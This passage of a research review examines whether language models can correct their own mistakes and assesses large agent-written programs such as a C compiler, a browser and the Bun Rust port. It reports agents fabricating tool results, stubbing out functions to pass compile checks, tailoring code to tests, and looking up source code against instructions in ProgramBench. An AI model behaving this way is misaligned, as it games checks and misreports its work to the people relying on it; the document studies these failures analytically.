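| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so GPT-4's first drop in maths amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is far too large to be chance. The wrong options on those questions often looked relevant, and the researchers think that asking the model to review its answer led it to pick a different option.

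A short calculation shows why a review can easily do harm. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the review repairs a share *s* of the wrong answers but spoils a share *f* of the right ones, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)s$$

Self-correction raises accuracy only if *s*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *s* is the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers, *f* is the rate at which it spoils right ones, and *a* is the accuracy of its first answers. At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5%, *s* would have to be more than 21 times *f*. The more accurate the first answers are, the more reliably the model has to recognize which ones are wrong.

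Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that two of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so two different random guesses among the other four would have corrected half the wrong answers on average, raising the score to 87.9%.

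Another reported success at self-correction came from a weak first prompt. The task was to write text that used certain words, and the review instructions explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the score rose to 81.8% without any review, and adding a review lowered it to 75.1%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that unaided review works if the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong and the model always picks its most probable token. Its evidence comes from four models and has no error bars. Huang and colleagues had already met both conditions with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy still fell, though only slightly for GPT-4-Turbo. Their conclusion seems safer for models from 2023.

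### Rewarding the correction

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to directly train the missing ability to self-correct. Their method, SCoRe, gives a model two attempts at each problem. Between the attempts, they tell the model that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it does.

The researchers first trained the model to predict corrections to its wrong answers. They either collected cases in which the model had corrected itself or paired its wrong answers with right ones. The resulting models mostly left their answers unchanged. One got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting new mistakes of its own.

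Rewarding the second attempt didn't work much better. A model can earn that reward by learning to repair its first attempt, or by getting the first attempt right and changing nothing. Both can score equally well on the training problems, and the model drifted towards the second strategy.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The old mistakes keep coming, so the model can improve its score only by repairing them. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus for progress:

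$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, the second attempt scores 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In theory, deliberately answering wrong and then correcting the answer would score highest, with a total of 3 over both attempts against 2 for being right twice. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first attempts at maths problems became more accurate.

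| Share of problems | Maths, before | Maths, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Wrong, then repaired | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Right, then spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Right in the end | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |

Kumar and colleagues used reward to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers in maths and Gemini 1.0 Pro to do so in code. Flash's maths accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts before training and rose by 4.4 points afterwards. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29 out of 500 problems, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct. In code, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers, and the model couldn't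 see the tests. The code results are therefore the better evidence that reward can teach a model to correct its mistakes unaided.

Rewarding the model only for right answers was not enough to teach it to correct itself. When the researchers trained it on single attempts, 61.8% of its first answers were right, but only 59.4% were right after it reviewed them. It learned to correct itself when it was rewarded for doing so. The policy view would predict this, though the comparison with imitation is a little unfair to the prediction view, because the examples to imitate came from a model that was bad at correcting itself.

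### Whether DeepSeek's reward taught backtracking

DeepSeek's model appeared to learn to correct its mistakes even though its training had no bonus for correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's account of its reasoning models, describes training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards for correct final answers in a set format to produce R1-Zero. R1-Zero's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over the problem from the start. DeepSeek concluded that reflection had emerged from reward, without anyone teaching it.

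In DeepSeek's training run, the word "wait" hardly appeared early on and became much more common after step 8,000 of 10,400. Some of that increase may come from a higher length limit, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and responses became much longer at that point. Reports from other training runs differ on the timing. *SRPO* (2025) describes little checking at first and more as training went on, while *Logic-RL* (2025) reports some reflection by step 10, followed by steady growth with no sudden jump.

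Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. Its answers already contained "wait", "aha" and attempts to verify earlier steps. R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. They also found a flaw in GRPO, the training method, that could lengthen answers. GRPO divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is a tenth of the penalty for one of 1,000. Training can therefore favour long wrong answers over short ones, even if the extra text doesn't help.

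The base model could have learned the habit from its training text. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a lot of written-out reasoning and web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found self-reflection in a small pretrained model, though much less often than in a version fine-tuned on the output of a reward-trained model.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reward directly to a base model that didn't use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". In OLMo-3, whose developers release every stage of training, the word's frequency rose from about 0.04 to 4 occurrences per thousand tokens during a stage that added reasoning traces to the training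 text. Reward later raised it to about 12.7. A different reward recipe, applied to the same base model, didn't raise it.

So far this looks like a change in how often the model uses a habit it inherited. But Kou and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-3 wrote "wait" at the right moments. They gave it the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether the word appeared within the next two sentences.

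| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reward | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Reward made the model better at noticing errors but also somewhat quicker to raise false alarms. If one step in twenty were wrong (a figure chosen for illustration), about 13% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow a real error, compared with 11% before. A false alarm may only waste some tokens, because the model can recheck the step and find that it was right.

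Writing "wait" is also not the same as being able to correct a mistake. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to write "wait" and then trained it by reward. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. All these models had at most 32 billion parameters and were solving maths problems, so the results may not carry over to the largest coding models. Still, the results make it likely that R1-Zero learned its way of doubting itself from text, and that reward changed how often, and perhaps how well, it used it.

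### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the necessary knowledge. In one version of a test item, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with the answer 3. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the knowledge needed to correct the error.

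Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that don't reason before answering. This figure is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own rather than the user's, not the share of errors that the models missed. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%, although it failed to correct 72% of its own errors.

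Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. The table shows average accuracy when the error was in the model's own reply.

| | No reasoning | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui's explanation is that polished text rarely shows anyone correcting an error, because people usually publish the finished version. In the ordinary fine-tuning data that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contained 30 such words in one of the three datasets written by reasoning models and 170 in another. A model trained on polished answers learns to treat a written answer as final. When "Wait" appears in a text, the writer usually goes on to recheck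 what came before.

This is some of the best evidence for the continuation view, because whether a model used what it knew depended on what kind of text it seemed to be continuing. It also counts against a conclusion often drawn from that view, that models lack the ability to correct their mistakes. Models can also acquire the habit without any reward. After Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which also learned by imitating traces, improved similarly, though reward played an indirect part because their traces came from a reward-trained model.

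However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that objected to everything would do well on it. "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, so the model doesn't notice the error entirely on its own. The results don't show how many right answers the word would lead a model to change to wrong ones, which was the problem in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

Planted errors may also exaggerate the blind spot. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer for the rest. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted in the middle of their reasoning.

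The result gives agent harnesses another use, because they can supply test results or a separate reviewer's comments as text from outside the model, where models seem more willing to object. This may be partly why Anthropic's generator praised its own work while a separate evaluator, built on the same kind of model, could learn to criticise it.

### When the tools are wrong

An agent that relies on tool output to notice its mistakes can miss them when the tools fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, which return an error message, from silent ones, such as a result that is cut off without warning. Its test system runs agents on a real operating system and makes a chosen tool call fail. Agents sometimes made up a result even after receiving an error message. The paper proposes a monitor that checks what the tools returned, because asking the model to reflect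 doesn't help if a silent failure leaves no sign of the fault in its context.

*AgentCheck* (2026), which tests five agent set-ups on twelve types of fault, found a similar split. Average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for faults where a tool failed to run properly, and from 4.2 to 5.2 for faults where it ran but returned bad data. Gemini got the same total, 96 out of 120, in ReAct and in another harness. The samples are small, and a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent repaired anything, since the right response to bad data may be to report it.

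Recovery rates from such tests are hard to compare. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though a later tool call exposed the error in only one of them. An agent that keeps using a wrong figure after seeing the correct one has failed to notice the error, while an agent that never saw the figure contradicted may have been unlucky or may not have checked.

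Transcripts of ordinary runs show what agents do after mistakes that nobody planted. *Failure as a Process* (2026) sorts failed runs of command-line coding agents by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps on and by whether it ever acknowledged that the run had gone wrong. For successful runs, it counts the steps the agent needed to get back on course after a decisive error. These measures separate noticing a mistake from repairing it, which a success rate can't do.

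Repetition is a common failure. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Harder tasks probably account for some of the extra length. The paper also cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which failing agents repeated the same actions without adapting. That study found that an agent's action seldom contradicted the reasoning it had just written, but runs where this happened were much more likely to fail.

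*Wink* (2026) looks at coding agents that received instructions from outside after going wrong. Of the runs that then recovered, 39% had been stuck in a loop, 17% had needed telling not to do more than the user asked, and another 17% had needed the correct arguments for a tool. The runs that didn't recover failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of unrecovered runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the instructions | 37% |
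| The agent stopped too early | 22% |
| The editor or a tool malfunctioned | 19% |
| The code had a complex merge conflict | 11% |
| The agent misjudged the state of its work | 11% |

These percentages describe the make-up of each group, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to recover. When an agent was stuck in a loop, it could carry on after something outside it detected the loop, so its problem was that it hadn't noticed the loop itself. Other agents ignored their instructions, so telling an agent what to do isn't always enough.

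### Pattern, goal or test

Tests largely account for how agents notice errors and confirm repairs. Models are poor at noticing errors when they review their own answers, and agents that stop too early are poor at confirming that a repair worked. But the agent still has to choose the repair, and a failed test often gives little information about the cause. Zhu and colleagues' comparison also suggests that recovery depends partly on the model, since their reward-trained model recovered from the same errors more often than its base model did.

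It is less clear whether the model's share of the correction is a learned pattern or an effort to reach a goal. The blind spot and the effect of "Wait" fit a learned pattern better. SCoRe fits a goal better, because the model's behaviour followed what training rewarded. Made-up tool results are hard to reconcile with the view that the agent is pursuing the user's goal. They make more sense if the agent continues the record in the usual way, with a result after each call, or if training has taught it to aim for work that looks finished.

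Researchers could separate these explanations by using faults that nobody has written about. They could invent a small programming language, put its manual in the context, and include a rule that makes the usual fix for a familiar bug wrong. Each agent would work with an accurate test, no test, or a test that expects the wrong result.

| If recovery is mainly | Accurate test | No test | Misleading test |
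|---|---|---|---|
| A learned pattern | Far fewer recoveries than from familiar faults | The usual repair, which is wrong here | Changes to the code until the test passes |
| Directed at the user's goal | Nearly as many as from familiar faults | Checks that the agent writes for itself | A report that the test contradicts the manual |
| The work of the tests | Nearly as many as from familiar faults | Hardly any recoveries | Changes to the code until the test passes |

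The misleading test also distinguishes two goals that usually lead to the same behavior. If the second `page_count` test had wrongly expected four pages for nine items, the agent's first edit would have passed both tests. An agent trying to pass tests would have stopped there, while one trying to get the page count right should have objected to the second test. Training by verifiable reward could produce either agent, depending on how good the training tests were.

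The researchers would need some runs without a fault, to count false alarms, and a record of whether any tool result had exposed the error. They should also run a base model and its reward-trained version in the same harness. The condition without a test matters most, because the model then has to detect the fault without that help. If the reward-trained model regularly wrote its own checks from the manual and found the fault, while the base model applied the usual repair and reported the job as finished, it would be hard to attribute the reward-trained model's success to the tests or to familiar text.

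## Whether large generated programs work, and whether they are new

Agents now write programs far too long for anyone to check line by line, so people judge them mostly by running tests. Three projects from the first half of 2026 show what agents can do at this scale, though the first account of each comes from a company that benefits if the project looks successful. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a compiler that Anthropic's own model wrote. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents wrote for Cursor, which sells a coding tool. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

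| | C compiler | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Harness | 16 agents in endless loops, with no manager | Hundreds of agents: planners, workers and a judge | About 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at once |
| Human part | Specification, tests, watching for mistakes | Goal, roles and prompts | Translation rules, supervision, reading some of the code |
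| Time and cost | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Close to a week, no cost given | 11 days, about $165,000 at list prices |
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | Over a million lines added |
| Checks | Test suites, real programs, comparison with GCC | Automated builds, many of which failed | Bun's existing tests, two reviewing agents per author |
| Result | Builds Linux for three types of processor | Partly works | Passes Bun's tests and is in everyday use |
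| Known defects | Slow output, one borrowed stage, broken older features | Long stretches that didn't compile | 19 regressions, since fixed |

### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini asked for a C compiler, written in Rust with no outside libraries, that could compile the Linux kernel. Each agent worked in its own container without internet access, and no agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and removed the file. A loop then started a new session, which had to learn about the project from the files alone.

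The job took nearly 2,000 sessions and 140 million output tokens, or 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished compiler. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens, so most of the output was reasoning, tool calls, code that later sessions replaced, and the like. The model revised the compiler heavily, so the project gives little evidence about whether a model could write 100,000 correct lines without revision.

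Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added tests when he saw the agents making new kinds of mistakes. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

The Linux kernel was difficult to compile because the job is a single task that either works or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini worked around this by using GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files hadn't triggered the fault. If it failed, the agent moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until few enough remained to identify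 the fault.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 of the kernel's 2,000 files expose a fault in the new compiler. A build that uses the new compiler for every file always fails. If each file instead has a 5% chance of being selected for the new compiler, the selection has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of the 20 files and a 38% chance of containing exactly one. Agents with different selections therefore tend to find different faults and can work in parallel. A selection contains about 100 files, so an agent can find a single file that exposes a fault by halving the selection seven times. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files of a particular pair, and the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

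GCC did much of the error correction here by detecting faults and narrowing down their location. The model still had to work out what was wrong in the compiler and fix it.

Carlini reports that the agents' compiler builds a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, compiles the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. On x86, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code, so the compiler calls GCC for this stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. It also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produces with every optimisation switched on run less efficiently than those GCC produces with none.

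Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked before. If each change fixes one fault and introduces *b* new ones on average, clearing *N* faults takes

$$\frac{N}{1-b}$$

changes. A hundred faults take 125 changes if *b* is 0.2 and a thousand if *b* is 0.9. Once *b* reaches 1, the work never ends. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped new changes from breaking existing code, which would lower *b*, but only for features that the tests cover. He still couldn't get several of the remaining faults fixed, and thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability.

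The result depended on the model as well as the tests. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He doesn't say how much the harness changed between attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from changes to the harness.

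### Cursor's browser

Cursor's first design also gave all agents equal status and had them claim and lock tasks through a shared file. Agents held the locks for too long, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin's team then divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each finished one task without thinking about the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

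With this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote a browser of over a million lines in about a week. Lin writes that new agents could still understand the code and make "meaningful progress". The post includes a video of the browser but no build instructions and no account of how well it works.

Two days later, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that an attempt to compile the browser ended with 34 errors. Several recent runs of the project's automated checks had failed, and Cursor had merged recent changes despite failing checks. The developer couldn't find a version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 commits (saved versions of the code). These findings don't establish a failure rate for the whole project, but they do show that Cursor accumulated a million lines of code without making sure they compiled.

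Embedding-shapes concluded that the agents had apparently never tried to compile the code. A less damning explanation is also possible: hundreds of workers were sending changes to the same branch, so two changes may have compiled separately but failed together. Either way, the main version was broken for long stretches, and Lin's remark that the workers could handle conflicts themselves seems too generous.

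Cursor seems to have repaired the project in response. A couple of days after the announcement, Willison noted that Cursor had apparently fixed the failing checks and added the missing build instructions in the previous 24 hours, and he followed the new instructions on a Mac. Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who claimed more than three million lines and said of the browser, "It *kind of* works". The consultancy Software Improvement Group called it a "somewhat functioning browser engine" and thought even that was impressive for a week's work. The browser also used an existing library, Taffy, for part of its page layout, so "from scratch" is a slight exaggeration.

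The browser is the weakest evidence of working code among the three projects. Comparing it with the compiler is still informative because both teams used many agents and a capable model. Carlini spent most of his effort on checks, whereas Lin's account is mostly about coordination and doesn't say what the workers had to test before submitting a change.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to specify when the program should free memory, and mistakes in doing this kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust by hand, and says the team would never have done it.

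He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out when each piece of data should be freed. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 files, staying as close as possible to the original. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translating agent's reasoning. In Tsui's experiments, models objected more readily to others' errors than to their own, and this arrangement suits models that behave that way.

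In one case, the reviewers noticed a bug in code that had compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the associated memory. Because the library doesn't close the connection until slightly later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

The first full run failed after about two minutes because agents sharing a folder were undoing one another's uncommitted work. Later, when Sumner asked for everything to compile, agents replaced the bodies of functions that caused errors with placeholders. The code then compiled, but the agents had passed the check without achieving its purpose. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem went away within hours. Throughout the project, he corrected the instructions that produced the code instead of editing the code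 himself.

The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors to get the translated code to compile. They then turned to Bun's own tests, which are written in TypeScript and so work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite makes almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He says no test was skipped or deleted.

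The port still introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that function in every build, but Rust leaves the kind of assertion the agents used out of release builds, along with the function call inside it. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for users but still worked in the developers' test builds.

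Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code and marked as such in a comment. It reduced the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

Other people have since confirmed that the port works in practice. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files inside it. The first stable Rust version of Bun was out by late August. According to Sumner, it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

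### Kelley's objection to the tests

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had already fallen out with the Bun team, so he isn't a neutral critic. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he reasonably asks why the Zig version had so many bugs despite passing the same tests, if those tests were good enough to justify shipping a million lines of unreviewed code.

In a port, passing the tests shows that the new code behaves like the original in the cases they cover, which is what Sumner most needed to know. The Zig version's old bugs had survived because no test exposed them, so a faithful translation would keep them and still pass. Kelley is right about behavior the tests don't cover. A mistake in translating an untested feature would go unnoticed, as several of the 19 did, and "known regressions" doesn't include any that users haven't found yet.

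Kelley's word "unreviewed" is a little unfair, because two agents had reviewed every change and Sumner says he read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original. But Kelley presumably means review by people, and no person had read all of the code.

Kelley also disputes some of the benefits. He attributes the higher speed to a form of optimisation that Zig has always supported, and says the work that made Bun smaller had nothing to do with changing languages. In a Zig forum thread about his post, also called *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a commenter argued that the quoted price is too low because a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the usual Rust style, and Bun's team still has to pay for that part. Sumner acknowledges that the code closely follows the Zig version and that about 4% of it is in blocks where Rust's memory checks are relaxed.

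The port still succeeded, and Kelley admits he hadn't thought the technology could do it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the project as careful engineering and credits the sequence of guides, trials, reviews and tests. This defence also gives much of the credit to Sumner and his harness.

### What a compiler engineer found

Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, read the agents' compiler and its full history for his review, *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). LLVM and GCC are the two compiler projects whose designs dominate the field. Lattner runs a company that sells AI infrastructure and wants his staff to use coding agents heavily, but he also has a strong reason to notice when someone reuses his designs.

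The compiler's coherence impressed him. Earlier tools wrote one function at a time, while this compiler had a consistent structure across its parts. The first large commit set out the basic architecture, and later work filled it in. A compiler is a good test of the ability to keep a large program consistent because its stages must agree exactly on the format of the data they pass along, and one wrong transformation can silently produce a faulty program.

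Lattner also recognised almost everything in the compiler. Its internal language uses instructions and concepts with the same names as LLVM's, such as `GetElementPtr` and `Mem2Reg`. He considers it obvious that the model had trained on the code of LLVM and GCC, and says it effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. Other people had found standard files that closely resembled existing ones. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the model could still have reproduced code from its training data without looking anything up.

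Lattner writes that he sees "nothing novel in this implementation" and compares it to a good textbook implementation, the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project.

Carlini asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, and even specified the general type of internal language that LLVM and GCC use, so the task didn't call for novelty. Departing from the standard design without a good reason would have been worse engineering. The lack of new ideas therefore shows what the model did when a known design was enough, but not whether it could have come up with another one. The agents' failure at the 16-bit stage is more revealing in one respect, because a solution already existed. GCC fits that code into the available space.

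Lattner learned most from the mistakes. Several design choices seemed to him to aim at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general, and the project's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm that it does worse outside them. This is awkward for a simple version of the continuation view. A faithful continuation of LLVM's code would contain LLVM's general solutions, so shortcuts tailored to a test suite are a departure from it. They are what one would expect of a model trained to pass tests, or of a loop that keeps asking for work until the tests pass. (People also write such shortcuts, so the training text may contain plenty of examples.)

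### Ports, reimplementations and original designs

Whether a large program counts against the continuation view depends on how much of it the model could have taken from existing code.

| Kind of work | What already exists | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Port, such as Bun | The whole program, in another language | Accurate translation, repeated across thousands of files |
| Reimplementation, such as the compiler or the browser | Similar programs in the training text | Recalling a known design and making all its parts fit |
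| Original design | Only a need, and perhaps some useful parts | Choosing a structure that no existing program supplies |

Nobody had written Bun in Rust before, so the agents can't have copied an existing Rust version. But the original code determined nearly every line of the port, and the model had that code in its context. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can work accurately through a very large job, but it shows little about whether they can design software. In the regressions, the model wrote the line that most resembled the original where the meaning called for a different one. This looks like what one would expect from a model that predicts continuations, though a human translator in a hurry might well do the same.

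In a comment that Willison reposted, the developer Paul Dix says people undervalue the port when they say that the agents had an "oracle" to compare against. He thinks the point is that anyone who can build a way to check the result can now get complex software out of a model. This seems right in practice, but it makes the oracle more important to the explanation, because many programs don't have one.

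Reimplementation is the hardest case to interpret. A model that remembered large parts of LLVM would produce something like it, but so would a model that understood compilers well enough to design one, particularly if it had learned from LLVM's code. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the task so that memory helps less.

### Programs rebuilt for hidden tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, tested whether agents could write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one. The agents were given the finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and could choose any language and structure for their version. They could run the original as often as they liked but couldn't read its machine code or use the internet. The 200 programs ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite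 and the video software FFmpeg.

The agents never saw the tests that decided their score. The researchers created these tests by having another agent explore the original program and record how it responded to various inputs. They threw out any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program could pass. The typical program had 770 tests.

In May 2026, none of the nine models rebuilt any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The models did better on small tools than on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Stronger models have come out since, so these results measure the models that wrote the compiler rather than the best current ones.

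A program counts only if it passes every test, so "none" sounds worse than it is. A rebuilt program with a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all 0.04% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Tests of the same program aren't independent, and 95% is still well below both levels, but many programs could do most of their job even when the score is zero.

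The contrast with Carlini's compiler is still striking, since ProgramBench includes a small C compiler and Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested. Spending explains some of the difference, as Opus 4.6 used about $11 per program, compared with almost $20,000 for Carlini's compiler. But the ProgramBench agents rarely ran out of time or steps, and in 98% of runs they stopped because they decided they had finished. They had a reference program to compare against, much as Carlini's agents had GCC, but they had to work out which comparisons to make, while Carlini had done much of that work for his agents in advance.

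Blocking the internet turned out to be necessary. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of models judged that the three stronger agents had cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The source code may also be in the training text, and blocking the internet doesn't stop agents from remembering it. The researchers therefore repeated the test and required each agent to use a different language from the original. If the agents mostly reproduced code they remembered, this should have lowered their scores. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others stayed about the same. So remembered source code can't be the main explanation for what the models got right in general, although it may have helped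 Claude. Claude's scores could also have dropped for another reason, such as Claude having picked the most suitable language the first time.

The programs didn't resemble the human originals much, either. Among those that passed at least 75% of their tests, the typical program had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the originals. The models wrote far fewer functions and made them longer. GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all its code in a single step and barely revised it.

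When rebuilding a known program, most of these agents put nearly everything in one place. On a simple reading of the continuation view, they should instead produce repositories like the ones in their training text, with many small files in folders. Short scripts are also common in the training text, so a defender of that view could say the models were continuing those. The result fits the policy view slightly better, because tests that check only behaviour don't reward tidy code.

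### Code that has to change

Tidy code matters when someone has to change it later. Carlini's agents had trouble with this near the end, and a benchmark called SlopCodeBench measures it by having agents maintain code through a series of changes. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard includes models from September 2026:

| Model and harness | Strict score | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, highest effort | 16.3% | 69.4% |
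| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 13.3% | 72.4% |

The agents satisfy the core requirements about 70% of the time and the strict standard only about 15% of the time. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 196, so Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is three items. Newer models have hardly improved on the strict score, although scores on other programming tests have risen quickly. This suggests that repeatedly changing a program is difficult for current agents in a way that writing the first version isn't. A harness designed for the purpose might do better, since these runs used Codex and Claude Code without modification.

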